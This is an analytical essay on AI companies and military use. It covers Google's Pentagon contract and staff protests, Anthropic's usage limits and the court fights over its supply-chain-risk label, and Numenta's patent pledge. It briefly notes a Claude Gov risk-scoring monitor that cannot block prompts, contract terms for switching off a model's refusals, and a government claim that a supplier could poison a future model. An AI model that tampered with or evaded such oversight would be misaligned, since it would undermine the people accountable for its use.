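As the deal was becoming public, more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*, the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The employees asked Google to reject all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted by Common Dreams. This demand went further than a ban on weapons. Google already saw little of what its ordinary government customers did, and would see even less on a classified network.

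Google has not published the contract. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the technology news site The Information, whose reporting Common Dreams and Nolan describe.

| Reported term | Effect |
|---|---|
| The government may use Google's AI for any lawful purpose | Google adds no limits of its own |
| The AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight | Both sides state an expectation |
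| Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | Google cannot stop a lawful use that it objects to |
| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks | Google may have to switch off the model's refusals |

Reuters reported that the second term does not allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance without human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that it creates no enforceable obligation. The wording supports the experts, since "should not" is much weaker than "shall not", and the next term denies Google a veto. It is also unclear whether the phrase about human oversight applies only to weapons or also allows mass surveillance if somebody supervises it.

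The contract's reliance on the law also adds little restraint. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, while Google's had no such guarantee. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee. On the available evidence, Google accepted the weakest limits of any company whose terms are partly known.

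On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, covering classified networks. When Warren wrote her letter, the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms except that they covered all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of every contract and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language.

### Why nobody outside could object

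Google's principles and OpenAI's usage policy failed in the same way. Each company published a rule that employees, customers and the public came to rely on, but their reliance gave them no right to have it continue. When the company wanted to do something the rule forbade, it changed the rule first. A regulator can punish a company for lying about its current practices, but a company that has openly replaced a policy no longer claims to follow it.

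A promise is credible only while the chance of effective action against a breach, multiplied by the loss that action would impose, exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. Many people noticed when Google and OpenAI withdrew their military bans, but outsiders could only complain, so the chance of effective action stayed low.

*G*, the gain from breaking the promise, rose. The $200 million Pentagon award cannot explain this by itself, because it is less than 0.1% of the roughly $350 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2024. Future business probably mattered more. Common Dreams mentions a reported hope of $6 billion in further AI deals by 2027. Google could also argue, as Nolan writes, that refusing the Pentagon's language would carry significant legal and business risks, since the Pentagon had by then punished Anthropic for refusing. Avoiding such a penalty is part of *G*,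 so a government can increase *G* without paying anything.

A contract with only the Pentagon would not have solved the problem, because Google and the Pentagon could have agreed to drop the limit. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026) calls the American reliance on regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate". An outsider would have had a say only if Google had given it a right in advance, for example by requiring an independent body's consent before changing its principles.

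### What employees can do

Employees have no right to veto a contract either, but a company needs their work. That leverage ended Google's part in Maven in 2018 but was not enough in 2026, even though the open letter eventually received about a thousand signatures.

Nolan's interviews suggest several reasons. Layoffs and the prospect that AI could replace engineers have made managers less afraid of threats to resign. A former employee who left over Maven said that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Google also never clearly told staff about the new contract, so some did not know there was anything to protest. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. By the end of August 2026, its staff could choose among models from Google, OpenAI and xAI (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise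 genAI portal*).

In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a pledge whose signers would "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. More than 5,000 people signed, including Google employees such as Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who is now the company's chief scientist. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.

It is debatable whether the signers can keep this pledge while building Gemini, the model Google supplies to the Pentagon. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, and a signer could argue that making a general-purpose product does not count as supporting one possible use of it. But a customer that wants autonomous weapons can use the model to help design them or to select targets, and Google has given up the right to object. The pledge does not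 define "support" and nobody is responsible for interpreting it, so each signer can decide that he or she has kept it.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over the contract, has written a detailed account of trying to prevent it. The account is one participant's view, and readers cannot fully check it because he omits most of what colleagues told him in private. Turner believed that Google could cope with losing a hundred engineers but not a few of its most important researchers, so he concentrated on Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

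Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal under which Google would have kept its AI out of systems that choose and attack targets without human control over each attack, and barred customers from using it to profile people in bulk. The proposal still allowed uses in missile defence and logistics. A seven-member body would have reviewed contracts, and AI staff would have learned through a yearly report if management overruled the body. According to Turner, Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who had not given him an assessment when Google signed. Turner also says senior managers had assured him that Google would not accept an "all lawful uses" deal.

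Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to resign, and infers from its weak terms that he made no such threat. Turner may be right, but Dean may have pressed Pichai privately and failed to persuade him, or decided that he could achieve more by staying. Pichai might also have accepted his resignation. Nobody has tested Turner's theory that one famous researcher has more influence than a thousand ordinary ones.

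There is better evidence that employees made Pentagon officials nervous. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the researchers' support for Anthropic added to the officials' doubts. A protest can therefore still hurt a company's reputation as a military supplier eight years later. It may also make the next contract worse, because a customer that expects a supplier to withdraw has more reason to insist on terms that give the supplier no veto.

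Since the deal, some employees have resigned and others have tried to unionise. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes an attempt to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Liguori, who had joined to work on electricity grids, said she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Resigning keeps a person's own work out of the contract but removes a critic from the company. A union could let employees object together without leaving, though a British union would have limited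 influence over a contract that the American parent company signs.

### The case for working with democratic governments

Nolan reports that Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Hassabis argues that democracies face serious threats and need the best technology to meet them. If the leading laboratories in democratic countries refuse to help, authoritarian governments whose companies cannot refuse may gain a military advantage. Someone worried about one country dominating the world with AI could support the Pentagon contracts for this reason.

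The companies can also argue that elected governments, not technology executives, should decide how a country defends itself. A chief executive who could switch off an army's AI during a war would have a great deal of power that no voter had approved. This is a good argument against letting Google veto individual operations, but a weaker one against letting it refuse to supply certain kinds of product, since manufacturers do that all the time without taking control of defence policy. The argument about authoritarian rivals is also weaker against such refusals, because Google could help defend a democracy against missiles and cyberattacks while declining to help with mass surveillance of its citizens.

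Hassabis also told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that principles written years in advance will probably set the wrong limits, and that a governance board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis. He came to think he could do more for safety by earning Google's trust and taking part in its decisions. Principles do go out of date, as OpenAI's ban on all military use did. But influence inside a company is hard to observe, and the reported terms of Google's contract show little sign of his. Outsiders cannot know whether he prevented something worse.

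The democratic argument also depends on elected representatives being able to supervise how the armed forces use AI. Google's contract leaves the limits to the law, so Congress would have to enact any new limits. In July 2026, Warren was still asking whether the Pentagon used AI to select targets or to analyse bulk data about Americans, and what its suppliers had agreed to.

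## Anthropic's two limits on military use and the US government's response

Anthropic, which never promised to refuse military money, sold its Claude models to the American armed forces and intelligence agencies but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Google and OpenAI had already relaxed their rules by the time the Pentagon began demanding permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits, and in February 2026 the government barred it from federal work and declared it a risk to national security.

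Two courts have since ruled on the government's actions, one in favor of Anthropic and the other in favor of the government. The fullest account of the facts is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what neither side disputed.

### A military supplier with two conditions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 Anthropic accepted an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later Anthropic arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

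By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers let them analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of it and carry out offensive cyber operations. IIIM's policy would have ruled out nearly all of this work. Anthropic's two remaining limits were narrow and did not cover surveillance of foreigners or weapons that a person controls.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address". Better models could resolve the reliability concern, so a limit based only on that concern might be temporary. But in a January essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism",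 a danger that more capable models would increase.

Anthropic had no way of checking whether the Pentagon respected either limit. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". After Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only through a leak or an official's admission. It could then have sued or refused to supply its next model.

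The Pentagon fought hard over limits it could have broken in secret, plausibly because its own lawyers read its contracts. A military lawyer who knows that the terms forbid something may stop it even if the supplier would never find out. Contractual limits can therefore work through the customer's staff, but only while the customer cares about keeping its agreements.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He announced the change under a heading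 that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the emails stayed polite. Amodei wrote that he based his proposals on knowing how the models fail and was not second-guessing the department's operations. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The public argument was sharper. Amodei discussed autonomous weapons and surveillance in a New York Times interview, while Hegseth said he would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

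Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency.

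Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers to direct private industry for national defence. He would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. This contradicted his first threat, which treated Claude as too dangerous to use. According to the legal website Lawfare, the administration had apparently abandoned the second threat by the Friday deadline in favour of the designation and a government-wide ban.

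Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as accounting.

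The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies quickly began cutting off access. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract to say, "I think we are very close here."

### The agreement OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful uses" standard, although Bullock noted that the published part of the contract seems to rule out certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI and the Pentagon had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer".

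In the agreement's favour, safeguards built into the product could in principle stop a forbidden use, which Anthropic's contract terms could not. If OpenAI controls such safeguards, it may have obtained part of what Anthropic wanted without losing the customer. Keeping the contract also lets a supplier continue to argue for better terms without having to persuade the government from outside.

In a memo to his staff, which The Information later published, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department said about these issues "straight up lies". He had just lost a major customer to a competitor, so he was not a neutral judge. But the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" gives some independent reason for doubt, since it suggests that the Pentagon wanted weak safeguards.

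The value of the surveillance guarantee depends on how far it goes beyond existing law. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But a promise to obey the law would not prevent the bulk analysis of purchased data, which is legal.

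Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, jointly filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity on 13 March and again in April, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people best able to understand how AI might cause "catastrophic misuse".

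Joint action by rivals' employees could matter because the Pentagon can replace one supplier only if another is willing to take its place. If staff at all the leading laboratories refused the same work, their employers would find it harder to accept contracts that a rival had turned down. A court brief is a much weaker step, since it does not bind the signers' employers or commit the signers to refuse anything. OpenAI had already signed a deal with the Pentagon by the time of the brief, and Google agreed to classified work about six weeks after the first filing.

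### Two laws on supply chain risk

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts ruled. Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that foreign powers could attack the military through the global trade in computer equipment. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from procurement for national security systems. These include systems for intelligence, military command and weapons.

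The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. In 2012 the Pentagon described the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Before using the power, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

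The other law is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk is similar but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, so it is easier to apply to an American company. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under this act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on 9 March and sued the same day in federal district court in San Francisco over the 2010 law and the two social media posts. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the two designations rested on different statutory authority.

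Neither designation was routine. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the use of section 3252 against Anthropic unprecedented.

### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

The government's entire reasoning under the 2010 law was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the department with a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and rose further when it sought a role in approving operations and criticised the department in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude during active operations.

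The technical part of this argument failed in court. Anthropic showed that a model does not change after delivery and that the company cannot access it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it. Government lawyers stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might secretly poison a future version before delivery. They conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic's lack of control over delivered models was one of its best defences, though it also made the company's limits hard to enforce.

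The complaint about an approval role had more substance. Michael stated under oath that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would need to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have offered exceptions to make its limits more flexible, but ruling on requests during an operation would involve its executives in individual military decisions, which a flat ban would not.

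The operation that the executive questioned is a weaker example. The executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and the record does not show whether the comment was about Claude's competence, the law or morality. Nobody at Anthropic acted on it, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the use.

### The ruling for Anthropic in San Francisco

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she gave Anthropic summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on most of its claims.

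Lin ruled first that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government's lawyers argued that a contract dispute is not speech, and that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe them, because Claude had been under the same limits for two years while officials praised it and granted it high-level clearances. Nothing in the written record referred to a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's statement, in posts that attacked its "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael repeatedly cited the company's behaviour in the press in his memo.

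She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it never gave the company notice of the accusations or a chance to answer them. A short exchange might have corrected the mistake about remote access.

Lin held that Congress had aimed the 2010 law at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly and openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped safeguards. He told Congress that nothing less intrusive would work, without discussing any alternative. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. Government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic and admitted that no statute authorised it.

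Lin thought the stated reasons were a pretext, partly because officials later sought Anthropic's help with sensitive systems, which a government would not normally do if it believed the company was a saboteur. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

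Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed its claims against several agencies that had taken little or no action. Her ruling protects a company's right to argue publicly for limits, but doesn't require the government to accept them. The department can still choose another supplier because it dislikes Anthropic's terms. Another article in Lawfare had recommended this result, noting that officials could end contracts for convenience, decline to renew them or tell a contractor not to use Anthropic on a particular project.

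### The ruling for the government in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The three judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

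At oral arguments in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson told the government's side that Hegseth's decision was "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence that Anthropic had been malicious.

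On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in case No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's label. The majority held that the department had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk of the kind the act covers (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). They also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, and that he had broken no limit in the act or the Constitution.

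| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | The designation |
| Was there a supply chain risk? | No; nothing suggested covert sabotage | Yes; the secretary had enough grounds to find one |
| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes, by punishing criticism and giving no hearing | No |
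| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won |

The difference between the laws explains part of the disagreement. An American company fits more easily under a definition that mentions "any person" than under one that requires an adversary. Lin was also reviewing broader actions, including a ban on private commerce that the government's lawyers would not defend.

But the wording of the statutes cannot fully explain the different rulings, because both courts also considered the Constitution and reached opposite answers. Lin examined whether officials really believed the reasons they gave. The majority in Washington gave the secretary much more room to judge how risky a new technology is. One argument for their approach is that judges know little about military operations. Yet if an unpredictable model is enough to create a risk, every leading AI company presents one. The secretary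 could then single out a company that had annoyed him, as Lin found Hegseth had done.

The Washington ruling supports the restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. The San Francisco ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and lets defence contractors buy Claude for work unrelated to the military.

The outcome of both disputes could still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides asked to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit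 ruled. Lin's August judgment has since replaced that temporary order, so the government would have to get the judgment overturned to restore the wider ban.

### What it cost to keep the limits

Before the injunction, Anthropic estimated that the government's actions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

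Anthropic made these estimates while asking a court for help, and the worst outcomes did not happen. Government lawyers pointed to reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the label had done little damage. The District Court gave this evidence little weight because the injunction was already in force by then. Nobody knows how many customers would have left without the injunction.

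Anthropic's refusal would be better evidence of commitment than IIIM's ten years without a known offer, even if Anthropic lost only a fraction of the estimated amount. It kept its limits even though, by late February, giving in might have protected billions of dollars in other sales as well as the $200 million agreement. The refusal may have brought some commercial benefits, such as the loyalty of staff and customers who disliked the Pentagon's demands, but Anthropic could not have counted on them to cover the loss.

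Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's without any findings or process. Her judgment reduces that fear, but the D.C. Circuit's decision revives some of it. A supplier thinking of setting its own limit now has to consider that the government might do more than cancel its contract.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI

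The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide whether a lawful military use is wise, because voters can remove them if they decide badly but can't remove Amodei. The same democratic argument supports Google's contract. It is a serious argument, though Hegseth put it crudely when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power".

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) contends on practical grounds that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a company selling a system the military comes to depend on and keeping a say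 in how the military uses it.

Commanders need to know before an operation what their tools will do. "Mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, so an officer searching a large database for one suspect might reasonably wonder whether the contract allowed it. If every supplier set its own limits, the armed forces would have to follow several companies' rules. The department could add that it has no plans to do what Anthropic fears, so the limits would only create doubt about legitimate work that comes close to what they prohibit.

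Anthropic agrees that the department makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict the technology "in an ad hoc manner". He presented the limits partly as a manufacturer's statement of what its product can safely do, and partly as a refusal to take part in a few uses that would damage democracy. The company also offered to leave quietly. The limits had been in force for two years with no recorded military complaint about Claude's performance.

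A fixed limit known in advance causes less uncertainty than a supplier's case-by-case objections. The real-time calls that Michael described would therefore have been the worst part of Anthropic's position, and the company could have answered much of the practical argument by giving them up. Clearer definitions would also have helped. The two sides were exchanging drafts until 4 March, so they could perhaps have negotiated the uncertainty away.

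The democratic argument is harder to answer. It justifies elected officials in choosing a supplier that accepts their terms, but not in punishing the one that declined or forbidding private companies to trade with it. Congress has still not banned lethal autonomous weapons or updated surveillance law for AI. Until it does, "all lawful uses" mostly means whatever the executive branch considers lawful, even though the executive branch is the body whose surveillance needs oversight.

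If Anthropic may attach conditions to military sales, so may other companies, including one whose owner objects to defending a particular ally. Most people who like Anthropic's two limits would dislike some other company's conditions. Such conditions are tolerable as long as the government can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's terms could not give it a veto over anything. Hegseth's argument would be much stronger against a company that had the only model good enough for the job.

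## Giving up exclusive rights to a design: Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project

Anthropic's limits on military use did not give anyone else rights to its technology. Numenta, a company of about 20 people in Redwood City, California, has given up much of its control over one of its designs. It lets anyone use the design and sell products built on it, without limiting military use.

Numenta's co-founder Jeff Hawkins wants to build machines that work like the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that people use to perceive, plan and speak. Nellis, in *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*, contrasts this with most current AI, which learns from huge fixed collections of text or images. Numenta's system is meant to gather small bits of information through sensors and keep revising its models of the world, as a child does with a new toy. The researchers hope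 it will eventually do anything the human neocortex can, which would make it AGI.

Numenta published the code, called Monty, in November 2024. In January 2025 it announced that it was moving the work to an independent nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, with seven full-time employees under the neuroscientist Viviane Clay. The Gates Foundation has paid part of the project's costs. Numenta kept the patents, and Hawkins sits on both boards.

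### A licence for the code and a pledge for the patents

Copyright protects code, while a patent protects an invention even if somebody else writes new code for it. Numenta therefore had to address both to give up exclusive rights to its design.

The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it, even as part of a closed commercial product. But the licence does not mention patents. Numenta's *What are the patent and licensing rules for my HTM implementation?*, an older forum post about its earlier technology, explains that if an outsider published their own version of that technology under the MIT licence, other people would wrongly assume they could sell whatever they built with it.

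For Monty, Numenta added a non-assertion pledge. The Thousand Brains Project's *Our Licence and Patent Pledge Explained* gives the full text, which has four clauses:

1. Numenta will not enforce "the listed patents" against anyone, on condition that they and their affiliates do not assert any patents, or profit from the assertion of any patents, against Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees.
2. If someone does file a patent suit against any of these, Numenta may use every legal remedy, including countersuing over the listed patents.
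3. Numenta gives no warranties about the patents.
4. The law of California governs the pledge.

The condition in clause 1 is broad. It refers to "any patents", so a company can lose its protection by suing over something unrelated to AI. The words about profit would also apply to a company that hands its patents to a litigation firm for a share of the winnings.

The pledge is less clear about who counts as a licensee. The word could mean only companies that have signed a licence with Numenta, or everyone who uses the technology under the pledge. The project says Numenta will assert the patents only to protect the open-source community, which fits the wider meaning. Under the narrower meaning, a company could sue most of Monty's users without losing anything. It might also be able to sue the nonprofit, because Hawkins's seat on both boards may not be enough to make the nonprofit an affiliate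 of Numenta.

The pledge also covers only the patents on Numenta's list. When the project launched, Will's *Numenta's New Open-Source Community & First Video Releases* directed readers to a separate web page where the company keeps the details. IPqwery's *Numenta, Inc*, a commercial database entry, shows 70 of Numenta's patents and applications. Many concern "sparse" neural networks and the chips that run them, and are closer to Numenta's other business of making conventional AI cheaper to run. Others describe machines that learn by sensing and moving, including two applications from 2024 that name Clay as an inventor.

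Numenta says it has pledged all its patents related to the project, but it decides which ones are related. A company that wanted to combine Monty with a sparse neural network would have to check the list patent by patent. Clay has said the project will keep patenting its findings and placing the patents under the pledge, though none of the four clauses requires this.

The project also gives up most of its trade secrets by publishing its research meetings well before the ideas appear in Monty. All these permissions apply now, whereas Microsoft's commercial rights under its contract with OpenAI were to end only when OpenAI reached AGI.

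### Why Numenta keeps patents it promises not to enforce

Keeping its patents lets Numenta threaten to countersue a company that sues over a patent it already owns on something Monty's users need, such as a camera or a robot's gripper. If Numenta had let its patents lapse, publishing the ideas would still have made it hard for anyone else to patent them later, but Numenta would have lost this defense. *Patent Pledges* (Contreras 2015), a survey by a law professor at the University of Utah, calls a pledge condition that allows such countersuits "defensive suspension".

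Suppose a manufacturer earns $30 million a year from warehouse robots that run on Monty. It also owns a patent on a gripper, and finds that a start-up with a licence from Numenta is using a similar one. The manufacturer expects to win $4 million in court. But once it sues, it no longer meets the condition in clause 1, and Numenta may sue it over the listed patents. If Numenta has a 40% chance of winning and getting a court to stop the robot sales, the manufacturer's expected loss in the first year is

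*0.4 × $30 million = $12 million*.

That is three times what it hoped to gain, so it should leave the start-up alone.

This threat works only against companies that use Numenta's inventions, so it doesn't deter firms that make no products and earn their money by buying patents and suing people over them. Clause 2 also allows Numenta to sue but doesn't oblige it to, and a company with 20 employees might hesitate to start an expensive case on behalf of a start-up.

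Users also give something up in return for free use of the patents. If Numenta copied the manufacturer's gripper, the manufacturer would have to choose between enforcing its own patent and keeping its protection under the pledge. Companies often make the same bargain by licensing patents to each other, and it is reasonable for most of Monty's users, who probably own few patents. A large company with thousands of patents might prefer to pay for an ordinary licence.

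### Whether a court would hold Numenta to the pledge

Numenta has little reason to break its promise now. Clay says Monty is nowhere near replacing anyone's job, so the patents would probably earn little in licence fees. If Monty succeeded, Numenta might be able to charge every robot maker in the world. *G*, the gain from breaking the promise, would then be enormous, and users would need to know whether a court would protect them.

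Maracke and Metzger, who have studied voluntary patent pledges, call the pledges' legal status ambiguous and "almost unpredictable". One difficulty is that a pledge on a website is probably not a contract. Contreras points out that it lacks everything the law requires of a contract, including an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange (*Patent Pledges Outside Standards Setting Organizations*, 2013).

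A user could instead invoke promissory estoppel, a rule that lets courts enforce some promises without a contract when people have relied on them to their detriment. But the user would have to show that they relied on this particular promise. A start-up whose founders discussed the pledge by email before choosing Monty could probably show this. A start-up that invested just as much, but whose engineers downloaded the code without reading the pledge, would have a much weaker case.

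Contreras would remove this difference. He argues that in markets where companies often make public pledges, courts should protect users without asking each of them to prove reliance. He also thinks a pledge's purpose should help decide whether it binds. In his view, courts should enforce a pledge made to persuade others to invest in the company's technology, but seldom one made mainly to improve the company's image. Courts have not settled the matter.

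His best-known example is Tesla. In 2014 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who "in good faith" wanted to use its technology. Some commentators dismissed this as publicity, but Contreras thinks Tesla had a sound commercial reason, because it sold cars, batteries and charging equipment and would gain if other manufacturers helped electric vehicles compete with petrol ones. Six months later Toyota offered free use of nearly 5,700 patents on hydrogen fuel cells, a rival technology in which it was a leader.

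Numenta also wants other people to build on its approach, so its pledge should be binding under Contreras's test. Its wording is better for users than Tesla's. Musk did not define good faith, and one critic suggested that Tesla might use the phrase to sue anyone who made a patent claim against it. Numenta states that condition openly. It also chose a governing law and disclaimed warranties, which would be odd in a mere expression of goodwill, so a judge could infer that the company expected the pledge to have legal force.

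Numenta has not said how long the pledge lasts or promised never to withdraw it. By contrast, Microsoft described one of its patent pledges as irrevocable, and the Eco-Patent Commons, a group of companies that shared patents on environmental technology, did not let members revoke a pledge even if they left. If Numenta did withdraw its pledge, people who had already built products would have a much better claim than those who started afterwards.

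They would also need evidence of what Numenta had promised. In 2011 the Eco-Patent Commons announced that Hitachi had pledged a patent on recycling parts. By mid-2012 neither Hitachi nor the patent was on the group's lists, and Contreras could no longer identify the patent. He proposes a permanent public register of pledges. Until one exists, a careful user of Monty would keep dated copies of the pledge and the patent list.

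### What happens if Numenta sells the patents or goes bankrupt

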